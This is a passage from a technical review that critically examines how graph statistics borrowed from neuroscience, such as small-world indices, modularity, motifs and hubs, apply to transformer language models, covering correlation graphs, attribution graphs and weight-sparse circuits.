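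Suppose each block adds a vector that is 30% as long as the current state and at right angles to everything already in the stream. The cosine similarity of two states k blocks apart is then 1.09 to the power −k/2, which is 0.92 for two blocks, 0.81 for five and 0.65 for ten. This similarity depends only on the number of blocks between the states, not on what the blocks compute.

We can turn 32 such states into a graph by joining every pair with a similarity above 0.8, meaning those at most five blocks apart. This gives 145 of the 496 possible edges. Dividing the states into four groups of eight consecutive ones gives

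Q = 100/145 − (65² + 80² + 80² + 65²)/290² = 0.69 − 0.25 = 0.44.

The approximation used earlier for Wang's graph puts the highest Q for a random graph of this size and density at about 0.27. The example's clustering coefficient is 0.73, compared with 0.29 in a random graph, and its small-world index is about 1.7. Nearby layers therefore look like communities in a small-world graph, although nothing in the example has been learned and no boundary between groups is special.

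Climate networks show a similar effect. *Complex networks in climate dynamics* (2009) attributes their high clustering to the continuity of quantities such as air temperature, which makes neighbouring places similar and produces many local triangles. In a transformer, layers close in depth correspond to neighbouring places.

Training can still affect the lengths and angles. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found that updates in the outer layers of Qwen3-8B tend to reinforce the stream's existing direction, while those in the middle layers are closer to right angles to it or even opposed to it. By the formula, right-angled updates change the stream's direction more than reinforcing ones of the same length. A layer graph might therefore divide in the middle because of training, but training isn't needed to explain why nearby layers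 are generally similar.

Transformer graphs also do not necessarily group by depth. In Wang's graph, built from virtual weights, the median distance between linked heads was five layers, compared with four for all pairs that could have been linked.

### Why correlation graphs contain so many triangles

If A and C each have a correlation of 0.8 with B, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.28. Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012) showed in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* how this constraint can make a randomly wired system look small-world. They simulated 100 units, randomly connected at a density of 0.1. At each step, a unit's activity depended on its own and its neighbours' previous activity, plus noise. After 300 steps, they correlated the units' activity and kept enough of the strongest correlations to match the density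 of the wiring.

| | Random wiring | Correlation graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering coefficient | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| Average path length | 2.16 | 2.31 |

The correlation graph has a small-world index of 2.04 relative to the wiring. Hlinka and colleagues then varied the size, density and strength of the connections. The index was above 1 in most settings, reached the hundreds in some, and was generally higher when they kept fewer edges. The bias remains even with infinitely long recordings. They conclude that a small-world functional graph may reveal little about the underlying system, although they don't dispute small-world findings in anatomical networks.

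A common null model swaps the ends of randomly chosen edges, which preserves each node's degree. Hlinka and colleagues found that this reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters* (Hosseini and Kesler, 2013) calls such null models "not a good choice" for correlation networks. The study correlated the volumes of 90 brain regions across people, separately for childhood leukaemia survivors and a healthy group, and tried three null models. Clustering differed significantly between the groups with the edge-swap null (p = 0.046), but not with a null that matched the distribution of correlations (p = 0.151) or one made from shuffled data (p = 0.371).

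The choice of null model can therefore change the comparison between two groups as well as the score of a single group. Hosseini and Kesler consider none of the three null models ideal, because the one that matches the correlations doesn't preserve the degrees. *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (2018) also recommends null models that respect the constraints on a correlation matrix.

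### What an untrained model already shows

One way to separate the effects of architecture from those of learning is to repeat the analysis on a model with random weights. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) covers Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, and includes this test for OLMo. Fernando and Guitchounts analysed OLMo before training (step 0), at step 471,000, and at the end of pretraining (about step 1.41 million).

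As in their earlier study of Llama, they recorded the stream's coordinates, or units, at the last token of 1,000 texts. They made a separate graph for each depth, with the units as nodes (4,096 in Llama and OLMo, 2,560 in Gemma) and each unit's 20 strongest correlations, positive or negative, as edges. Community detection found 6 to 87 communities per layer. These changed gradually with depth and had no sharp boundaries, as one would expect from the residual stream's continuity.

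The rule of 20 edges per unit always produces a graph, even when the units' activity is unrelated. With 1,000 samples and 4,096 independent units, a typical unit would have 20 correlations of about 0.09 or stronger by chance. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore tested whether the communities were related to how each block transforms the stream.

They measured this with the Jacobian, a matrix of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i after the block for each small change in unit j before it:

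Jᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ(l+1) / ∂xⱼ(l).

Because the block adds its output to the stream, J = I + R, where I is the identity matrix and R holds the sensitivities of the block's own output. For example, if the stream has two units and the block adds half of unit 1 to unit 2, the rows of J are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). The first column has length √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, so the block amplifies a small change in unit 1 by about 12%. The second column has length 1, so a change in unit 2 passes through at the same size.

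The first test measured how much of the Jacobian's variance the communities explain. Within each community and between each pair of communities, it replaced the matrix entries with their average, then measured how much of the matrix's total squared size remained. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the result with 100 random partitions into groups of the same sizes. In the untrained OLMo, the real communities explained more than the random ones in all 32 layers, with a median z-score of 19.2 (standard deviations above the random average). This was the largest effect in any model or checkpoint they tested.

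The identity path might explain this result, although this is an inference. If a block adds nothing, then J = I. With four units grouped as {1, 2} and {3, 4} both before and after the block, averaging J over each pair of communities keeps half of the sum of its squared entries. If the units after the block are instead grouped as {1, 3} and {2, 4}, averaging keeps only a quarter. Communities that persist with depth would therefore keep more than random groups drawn separately for each depth, even if the blocks did nothing.

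The second test, which gave a different result, concerned boundary units, whose connections are spread over several communities. The participation coefficient measures this spread. It is 0 for a unit with all its connections in one community and 0.5 for a unit with its connections split equally between two. Fernando and Guitchounts compared how much the Jacobian amplified the 10% of units with the highest participation and the 10% with the lowest, using column length as the measure of amplification.

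| OLMo checkpoint | Layers that amplify boundary units significantly more | Median effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0 of 32 | 0.007 |
| Step 471,000 | 14 of 32 | 0.124 |
| Step 1.41 million | 24 of 32 | 0.248 |

The effect size is the difference in average column length divided by the standard deviation across all units. The architecture is the same at all three checkpoints, so training must have produced the link. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a brain-style statistic can capture something a language model learned.

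The strength and direction of the link are less certain. Three other community detection methods found it in only 4, 8 and 12 layers of the fully trained OLMo, though none found it in the untrained model. The link was positive in 16 of Llama's 32 layers, but in Gemma it was positive in 4 of 42 layers and negative in 13. Fernando and Guitchounts relate the sign to how symmetric a layer's Jacobian is. In their account, nearly symmetric layers amplify boundary units, while strongly asymmetric ones suppress them.

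The Jacobians also leave out an important part of attention, the effect of queries and keys. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated them by passing each last-token vector through a block with no other tokens present, so each head could attend only to that token, whatever its queries and keys. The Jacobians therefore don't show how a block responds to a change within a sentence.

They also tested whether adjacent layers work together. They compared the 64 directions in which one layer's output is most sensitive with the 64 input directions to which the next layer is most sensitive, and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. The overlap expected by chance is 64/4,096 = 0.016 in Llama and OLMo. The average was 0.016 in Llama and the untrained OLMo, 0.032 in the trained OLMo, and below chance in Gemma. Adjacent layers can thus have very similar stream vectors without one layer's main output directions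 matching the next one's main input directions, so an edge between two similar layers is poor evidence that they form a module.

Removing the identity raised OLMo's overlap to 0.060 on average, and to between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14, so training created some coordination in those layers. Llama had no such peak.

Training had a clearer effect on how changes travel through the whole model. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all OLMo's layers, the effective number of directions that survived fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. In Llama it was about seven out of 4,096. These figures come from the Jacobians alone, without a graph or community detection.

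### Does a small-world index track reasoning?

In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) treated attention heads from all layers as the nodes of one graph. They gave the model questions from DRE-Bench, a test of abstract reasoning in which it has to work out hidden rules, and averaged each head's query vector over the answer. They compared every pair of heads with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which two sets of vectors are most correlated, and kept the strongest quarter of pairs as edges.

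Their small-world index uses global efficiency (E) in place of path length:

index = (C / C_rand) × (E / E_rand).

The table gives their results for 200 of the easier questions. Loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token of the correct answer, so lower is better. The number of heads comes from each model's published configuration.

| Model | Heads | Loss | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|---|
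| Qwen3 14B | 1,600 | 0.082 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,152 | 0.095 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,024 | 0.098 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,152 | 0.114 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 0.138 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 0.169 | 0.92 |

The models rank in the same order by loss and by index, and they kept that order on a set of harder questions. However, larger models usually reason better, and most of them also have more heads, which can affect the index. The number of heads doesn't fully explain the differences in index, because Qwen3 8B and 4B have the same number of heads but different indices.

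Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from training step 4,000 to 143,000. On the harder questions, its loss fell from 0.83 to 0.37 while the index rose from 0.46 to 1.19. Architecture alone can't explain a change within one model, so this is their strongest evidence that the index reflects learning.

The rise in the small-world index is weaker evidence of a connection with reasoning, since many properties of a model change steadily during training. The timing also doesn't fit well. Between the last two checkpoints, the index rose from 1.00 to 1.19, but the loss hardly changed (0.377 to 0.375). Almost all of the fall in loss therefore came before the index passed 1, the usual threshold for calling a graph small-world. There was no checkpoint at step 0, so the starting value of the index is unknown.

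Huang and colleagues built their null model by swapping edges, though they cite Hosseini and Kesler, who argue against using edge swaps for correlation networks. The swaps preserve each head's degree but not the layers its edges connect. An edge between heads in layers 10 and 11 may become one between layers 10 and 30. The null model therefore removes any grouping by depth, so that grouping is counted as small-world structure in the index.

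Closeness in depth could have a large effect on the index. If we linked heads only by how close their layers were, again keeping a quarter of all pairs, the index would be roughly 2.4, higher than for any of the six models. The real graphs must therefore reflect more than closeness in depth, but we can't tell from the index how much of their clustering comes from that closeness. Swapping only edges that span the same number of layers would be a better test.

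The similarity measure can also create hubs for a numerical reason. With 200 questions, each head's centred activity can vary in at most 199 dimensions. If two heads each use 110 of them, they share at least 110 + 110 − 199 = 21 dimensions, where they correlate perfectly whatever the heads do. The measure sums the correlations over all directions, so heads with more varied activity tend to get stronger edges. The size of this effect depends on how many directions remain after the method discards those that contribute least to a head's variance.

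### The pruning test

Huang and colleagues also divided the heads into communities and identified the heads that mattered most to performance. They gave each head a core score, which is the share of its connections that lie within its own community, and a bridge score, which is its participation coefficient. In Llama 3.2 3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads had low bridge scores, compared with 37% of the rest. High core scores were also more common among the important heads (49%, compared with 24% of the rest).

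Depth might explain part of this difference. In a graph grouped by depth, heads in the first and last layers have neighbours on only one side, so they tend to have low bridge scores. If those layers also matter more to performance, low bridge scores will correlate with importance even if a head's position among its neighbours has no effect. Comparing important and unimportant heads within the same layer would control for depth.

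The pruning method, Small-World Allocation, removes fewer weights from heads with high core and low bridge scores, and from layers that contain many such heads. It had the best average results for all six models. The table shows the perplexity of Qwen3 8B on Wikipedia text after two standard pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, removed 70% of its weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

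| How the weights to remove are shared out | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 71.1 | 30.1 |
| Best competing method | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| Core and bridge scores, by layer and head | 52.6 | 20.1 |
| By layer only | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| By head only | 97.6 | 40.1 |

The scores are useful for pruning, since the full method clearly helps. But using them only to choose between heads gave worse results than ignoring them. Using them only to choose between layers helped with Wanda and made almost no difference with SparseGPT. So these results don't support the idea that an individual head matters because of its place in the graph. The head and layer scores helped most when used together, and the layer scores may partly reflect depth.

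Pruned models also show that useful language modelling doesn't require an index above 1. With half of its weights removed, Qwen3 8B had an index of 0.92, but its perplexity was still 12.1.

### Predicting a model's performance from correlations

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, made a separate graph for each passage of text by correlating the hidden units of one layer over the passage's tokens. They then trained a simple probe, either linear or a small perceptron, to predict the model's perplexity on the passage from these correlations. For each model, they used about 10,000 passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens and tested the probe on passages not used to train it.

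The best probes trained on correlations between activations explained 89% to 91% of the variation in how well GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted particular texts. Probes trained on the activations themselves explained only 40% to 43%. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of correlations, the probe still explained more than 60%. The method also worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and middle layers gave the best predictions.

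The comparison doesn't show that this information lies in the shape of the graph. A layer with 768 units has 768 average activations but almost 295,000 correlations between different pairs, so the second probe has many more inputs. It also learns a separate weight for each pair of units, so renumbering the units would make the probe fail without changing the graph's clustering, path length or modularity. Zheng and colleagues say they have not identified small-world structure or modularity in these graphs.

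The text itself may explain many of the predictions. A repetitive passage is easy to predict, and it also makes a model's activity repeat, which changes the correlations. The same could happen in an untrained model with random weights, because repeated tokens still have identical embeddings. Running the analysis on such a model would show how much of the effect comes from the text alone. The comparisons are also between passages within one model, so they don't show that more capable models have different graphs.

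Zheng and colleagues tested the importance of hubs, the units with the highest degree. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the 50 main hubs were the same for every text. They then set 1% of the middle layer's units to zero in five models and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Zeroing random units reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while zeroing hubs reduced it by 45% to 70%. Zeroing the most active units reduced accuracy less than zeroing hubs did.

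This is good causal evidence that the hubs matter and are not simply the most active units. But they are hubs only in a particular basis, and rotating the stream could produce different ones. The fixed hubs may be related to the few coordinates with extreme values that training tends to produce, since those also stay the same across texts. Checking whether the two overlap would help show whether the hubs reflect the network of correlations or a few unusual axes.

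### Cortical signatures in a graph without wiring

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin (2026) looked for four properties of the cortex in the 270-million- and one-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Their nodes are features that a transcoder extracts from each MLP layer, 16,384 per layer. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes transcoders as models trained to approximate an MLP's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. The transcoders came from Gemma Scope 2, a collection that Google DeepMind (2025) released for every layer of the Gemma 3 models.

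Deng and Jin ran both models on a million tokens of educational web text and recorded which features of a layer were active together. They report that both models have small-world topology, modular communities, scale-free hubs (a few features with far more connections than the rest) and a dissociation between structure and function, with values similar to the cortex's. Many of the hubs and communities had recognisable meanings. Deng and Jin suggest that predicting text pushes a transformer towards an organisation like the cortex's.

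All four properties appear in both models, and the meanings of the features suggest that the communities are not just noise. However, features within one MLP layer have no wiring between them. Each takes the MLP's input and contributes to its output, so two features are active together because the same input activates both. Correlated regions of the cortex, by contrast, may have fibres between them.

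The fourth property, the dissociation of structure and function, is especially hard to compare. In a brain, it means that the anatomical and functional graphs differ. Features within a layer of a language model have no connections to each other, so their anatomical graph has no edges. A comparison therefore needs a substitute for that graph, such as the similarity of the features' weights, and no longer measures the same thing as in the cortex.

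Much of the rest could come from the text. Features that respond to chemistry will be active together because texts about chemistry contain many chemical terms, and these features will form a community in the graph. In a million tokens, two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens coincide about 100 times, while two that are each active on 10% coincide about 10,000 times. Unless the edges correct for this, common features will become hubs through frequency alone. The agreement between the two models doesn't rule out these explanations, since both have the same type of architecture and processed the same text. Useful comparisons would be an untrained Gemma and a graph of which words occur together in that text.

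A similar doubt applies to *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), which divides Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into parcels, the counterpart of brain regions. In both models, parcels associated with lower-level capabilities had more connections than those associated with higher-level ones. If the lower-level parcels lie in earlier layers, they could have more connections because more layers can use their output.

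### Communities that pass causal tests

Co-activation can nevertheless identify groups that affect the model's behaviour. Deng, Angstadt and colleagues (2026) grouped features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input. Some groups corresponded to concepts, such as a country, and others to relations, such as "capital city of". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways. This is stronger evidence than a high Q or small-world index, because it tests what the group does.

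The method had more trouble with transcoders, the type of model that Deng and Jin used. An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), tried to replace one translation language with another in Gemma 2 2B. It found causal groups for only seven words, and the replacement worked in 27% of cases. A community of transcoder features may therefore have a clear meaning but little effect on the output when removed.

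*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applied a stricter test to thousands of neuron communities in Llama 3.1 8B, requiring each to be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour within at least one layer. Groups of at most 128 neurons met this standard for 10.3% of new prompts, across behaviours including grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. The test shows that the communities reflect more than correlation, but only for those prompts.

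## Which transformer graphs could support meaningful statistics?

Most transformer graphs so far have one of two faults. The component graph links nearly every pair of nodes, so its statistics are the same before and after training. Correlation graphs link parts that may have no effect on each other. Two newer kinds of graph avoid both faults to some extent. Attribution graphs trace the features, often interpretable ones, that led a model to one answer. Wiring graphs of weight-sparse transformers link only some pairs of nodes, because few of the weights are nonzero.

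### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic draw a separate graph for each prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can stand in for the model's MLPs. Unlike in an ordinary transcoder, each feature can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs, from its own layer to the last. In an 18-layer research model, the version with this replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

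For each prompt, they add error terms to make up for whatever the features miss. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors from normalisation at their values on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which can be features, token embeddings or error terms. The edge from node s to node t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activity of s, and w adds up the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If s has an activity of 3 and w is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. If a second node has an activity of 2 and a w of −0.25, its edge is −0.5, and t receives 1.0 in total.

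One prompt asks for the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and gives the first letter, N. The model completes it with DAG. In the graph, features for the word "Digital" feed features that promote a D in the right position, which in turn feed features that promote DAG. The features for each word also have direct edges to the output.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. The graph for another acronym has 27, 55, 137 or 236 nodes depending on the pruning threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call their default thresholds arbitrary.

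The type of transcoder also changes the graph. For the same model, the average path from the prompt to the answer has 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. When the prompt is an analogy about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph merges these into features in layer 1.

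Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can misrepresent how a network computes its answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew that the first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without ever activating a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table that maps the inputs to the answer in one step. Training favours this shortcut because it penalises active features but adds little penalty when a feature that is already active also writes to later layers.

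The same study found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the model's top answer came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across the layers. Path length in an attribution graph may therefore reflect how the transcoder was trained more than how the model works.

Attribution graphs also leave out why a head attends to a particular token. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after another "Aunt", a model can continue with "Sally" because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" influenced the answer, so its statistics don't capture the step that found the name. The choice of features as nodes is open to question too, since Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons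 are as sparse a set of nodes as sparse autoencoder features.

### Motifs in graphs that cannot loop

Motif counts in attribution graphs describe how small groups of features interact, but the order of the layers determines much of the count in advance. Three-node cycles are impossible in any DAG. In a complete DAG, every three nodes form a feedforward loop, because the first has edges to the other two and the second has an edge to the third, so twelve components give 12 × 11 × 10/6 = 220 feedforward loops.

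Sparser DAGs also look unusual compared with random graphs that ignore node order. If three one-way arrows join three nodes, there are 2³ = 8 ways to choose their directions, of which six make a feedforward loop and two make a cycle. A DAG has no cycles, so every such triangle in it is a feedforward loop. A DAG therefore has a third more feedforward loops than the same graph would have, on average, if its arrows pointed in random directions.

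A null model that keeps only the order of the components and the density of edges can still mislead. Suppose each of 12 components connects only to the next three, which gives 11 + 10 + 9 = 30 edges and 28 feedforward loops. Random DAGs with the same order and number of edges average about 20 loops, because their edges can span any distance. The excess comes entirely from the short edges, and a null model that also keeps the number of edges of each length reproduces all 28 loops.

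Anthropic's researchers first noticed feedforward loops by eye. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, points them out in the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas influence the answer, Austin, both directly and through features for Texas. The paper describes these loops in individual graphs and does not compare them with a random baseline.

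*Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, a blog post by Michael J. Kenney, counts motifs in 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. LessWrong's automated screening rejected the post under a rule against AI-written work. These graphs link a much smaller share of their node pairs than a component graph does. One has 69 nodes and 876 edges, so it links 37% of pairs, compared with 94% in GPT-2 small's component graph. In all 99 graphs, feedforward loops were more common than in randomly rewired versions, with an average z-score of 25.7.

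Contrary to the post's description, the rewired graphs appear not to have kept every edge pointing from an earlier layer to a later one. Three-node cycles were significantly rarer than expected in 98% of the graphs, and the main patterns with two-way edges had average z-scores of −15 to −17. If the rewired graphs had kept the layer order, they would have contained no cycles or two-way edges, and the real graphs could not have had fewer. Part of the excess of feedforward loops therefore probably comes from layer order alone.

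Comparing attribution graphs with each other avoids some of this problem, since they are all DAGs. Kenney found very similar motif profiles for different kinds of task, from arithmetic to creative writing. He also compared graphs from the two types of transcoder for 21 prompts on the same model, Claude Haiku. Feedforward loops were the dominant motif in all 21 per-layer graphs, but simple chains were narrowly ahead in 13 of the cross-layer graphs. Prompts with relatively many feedforward loops under one type of transcoder did not tend to have relatively many under the other, so differences between prompts in these counts are poor evidence of differences in what the model did.

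### Communities, hubs and a global wiring diagram

Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand into supernodes, such as all the features that respond to "Digital". They tried clustering features by their output vectors and by the graph's adjacency matrix, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual work. These groupings are meant to provide useful labels, not to test whether a graph has more community structure than chance would produce.

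The hubs in a feature graph depend on which features researchers trace. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed each of 4,065 features in one layer of a model of gene activity in single cells and measured the effects on later layers. It found 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per feature. An earlier study traced only 30 selected features and found 52,116 edges, or about 1,700 per feature. The two studies' settings may differ, but a graph of selected features can clearly exaggerate how well connected a typical feature is.

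An attribution graph describes only one prompt, so it is not a wiring diagram of the model. For a more general map, Ameisen and colleagues use the virtual weights between transcoder features, which they describe as a "connectome" of the replacement model. Millions of features share one stream, however, so two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together. To remove this interference, they multiply the virtual weight Vᵢⱼ from feature i to feature j by a measure of joint activity,

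edge = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where E is an average over many texts. If the two features are never active together, the edge is 0 however large V is.

The corrected connections make more sense to people, but some connections with tiny virtual weights become strong because their features are often active together. The graph is therefore partly functional, and its communities could come from the topics of the texts, as in Deng and Jin's Gemma graphs. The correction also hides suppression, because a feature that silences another is rarely active at the same time.

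### Weight-sparse transformers

Interference is less of a problem if most weights are zero during training. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models of this kind on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that level, each neuron in a model with 2,000 residual channels (coordinates of the stream) would take input from two channels on average.

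Sparsity also makes the channels more suitable as nodes, because it ties the weights to particular axes. Gao and colleagues found that channels often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as how deeply a list is nested.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, holding the activity of every node outside the circuit at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

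Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Making a model sparser worsens its predictions, but making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both capability and interpretability. Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was difficult, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as a continuing challenge.

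Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, between its activity and that of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. This is early evidence that the two kinds of model share some mechanisms, but it doesn't show that their graphs have similar statistics.

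Follow-up studies give mixed support. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are individually interpretable, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested 16 circuits for predicting the next word of a simple story. With 20 neurons each, they reproduced the full model's probability for that word almost exactly on average. Removing a circuit cut the probability to a median of 12% of its original value, while in one test, removing 11 random neurons hardly changed it. For some prompts, much of the probability remained after removing the circuit, so other routes must have supported the same word.

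*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the finding of smaller circuits, but also showed that the search can find circuits the model does not use. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name had about 10 nodes. Drori then changed the task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate.

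In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those sentences. Drori attributes the failures to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The searches set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

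Sparse weights don't make every graph statistic informative either. In the graphs of Gao and colleagues, an edge can run from a channel to a neuron that reads it, or from a neuron to a channel it writes to. A read and a write of the same channel are separate nodes. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and only 9 edges, so it must consist of at least three disconnected pieces. We could connect the pieces by adding an edge from each write to every later read of the same channel. The graph would still contain no triangles, so its clustering coefficient and small-world index would be 0 whatever the model had learned.

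Alternatively, we could leave out the channels and join two neurons directly if one writes to a channel that the other reads later. Triangles are then possible, but a single channel used by many neurons can create a large number of them, which is the residual stream problem on a smaller scale. For example, if ten neurons in successive layers all read and write the same channel, they form a complete DAG with 120 feedforward loops.

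### The dispute over borrowing from neuroscience

*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 position paper, argues for applying graph statistics from neuroscience to transformers under strict conditions. It asks researchers to declare their nodes, how they turn effects into edges, which prompts they use, their null model and the behaviour the graph should predict. Its main argument is that many questions about models concern relations between parts. For example, fine-tuning might change when a model refuses a request while leaving most of its weights similar. Comparing weights could miss a change in routing that a causal graph would show. Neuroscientists also have two decades of experience with null models and with how these statistics fail.

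The paper reports no experiments on transformers. It proposes eight tests, each with a result that would count against the paper's claims. One test uses patching, which means replacing part of a model's activity with activity from another prompt and measuring the effect.

| Subject | Claim to test | Would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world structure | Causal graphs exceed null models with the same architecture, and hubs improve predictions | The index matches the null and hubs add nothing to measures of single units |
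| Rich clubs | Well-connected parts link to each other more than their degrees explain, and tend to be important | There is no excess, or the overlap with important parts is at chance |
| Modularity | Communities match independently labelled functions | The match is at chance |
| Communication | A mixture of routing rules predicts behaviour best | One rule does equally well |
| Motifs | Motif profiles group fine-tuned models by behaviour | The profiles collapse under a calibrated null |
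| Steering | Nodes chosen by control theory overlap with those found by patching | The two sets do not overlap |
| Wiring cost | Trained models balance cost and efficiency better than alternatives | Other reasonable definitions of cost remove the effect |
| Changes over time | Recurring graph states during a text predict behaviour | The states fail on new data |

Declaring a choice doesn't make it the right one, and the paper names the number of choices as the main risk. Five choices with two options each give 32 versions of a graph. If each version had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. Real versions would overlap, which lowers this figure, but a researcher who tries many and reports only one could still easily mislead readers.

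Causal measurements don't remove the problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's measured effect varies greatly from one input to another, and that circuit-finding methods amplify this variation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met the tests' criteria well, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

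*Connections to network neuroscience*, a blog post by Carlo Nicolini, predicts that repeating a model's middle layers will increase the diameter (the longest shortest path) of that part of the graph, because the repeated layers are extra nodes in a sequence. This prediction is true by construction, so confirming it would not be evidence about reasoning. A link between diameter and scores on reasoning tests might provide such evidence.

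### Four checks on two graphs

Four checks would deal with most of these objections. The acronym graph and a circuit from a weight-sparse model show how the checks work. The circuit, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold.

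A statistic should stay the same whenever the model's function does, because otherwise it would be measuring something other than what the model computes. Rotating the stream doesn't change virtual weights, and it doesn't change the acronym graph either if the transcoder rotates too. Rescaling is a harder problem because, as in perceptron graphs, it can make all the edges into a feature ten times as heavy without changing what the model computes. The influence scores of Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem because they first divide each edge's weight by the total for all edges into the same node. Path length and motif counts have a related weakness, since they depend on the type of transcoder even when the model is the same. In the bracket circuit, rescaling can change the nonzero weights but not which weights are zero, so an unweighted graph stays the same.

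The null model should keep the order of the layers and the number of edges between each pair of layers. Otherwise, the test may only detect that the graph is a DAG or that its edges are short. For the acronym graph, it should also keep the order of the words, because no edge can run from a later word to an earlier one. The bracket circuit is too small for this test, but the whole sparse model is large enough. For that model, moving the nonzero weights at random within each matrix would give a suitable baseline. Density would be uninformative, because Gao and colleagues set the share of nonzero weights.

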